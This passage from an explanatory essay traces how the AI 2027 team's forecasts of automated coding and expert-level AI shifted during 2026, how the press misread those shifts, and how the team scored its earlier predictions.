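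Newspapers presented the revision as a postponed prophecy. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that several reports had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and the end of 2030 in January 2026. The team had stated its uncertainty in 2025, but readers remembered the single year in the story's title.

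The dates then moved earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI systems had done better than expected on METR's tasks. One of them had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, a change based on judgement rather than measurement.

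By August the team had added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on the revenue of AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that all three methods gave Kokotajlo basically the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since revenue and time horizons are different data. But the same person chose the parameters for all three methods, and each method feeds into the same model of how AI research speeds up. The team also says it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views.

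Its forecast dates are also now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The group no longer tries to account for the chance that governments react to warnings and slow development down. The group itself now advocates delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The best reason to give the team's work some weight is that parts of it can soon be proved wrong. The story contained dated predictions on topics such as computing power, revenue and the skill of AI systems, and the team has publicly scored them. In August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story, and it admitted misses, including a prediction that China would centralize its AI projects under the state. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland largely accepted the host's summary that the date and general shape of events were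 meant to be reasonable, while many of the details were unlikely.

None of the disempowerment models has a score of this kind. Park and colleagues could start one by stating how long a unit of time in their equations lasts and publishing a forecast of how a particular group of workers will perform on unaided tests next year.
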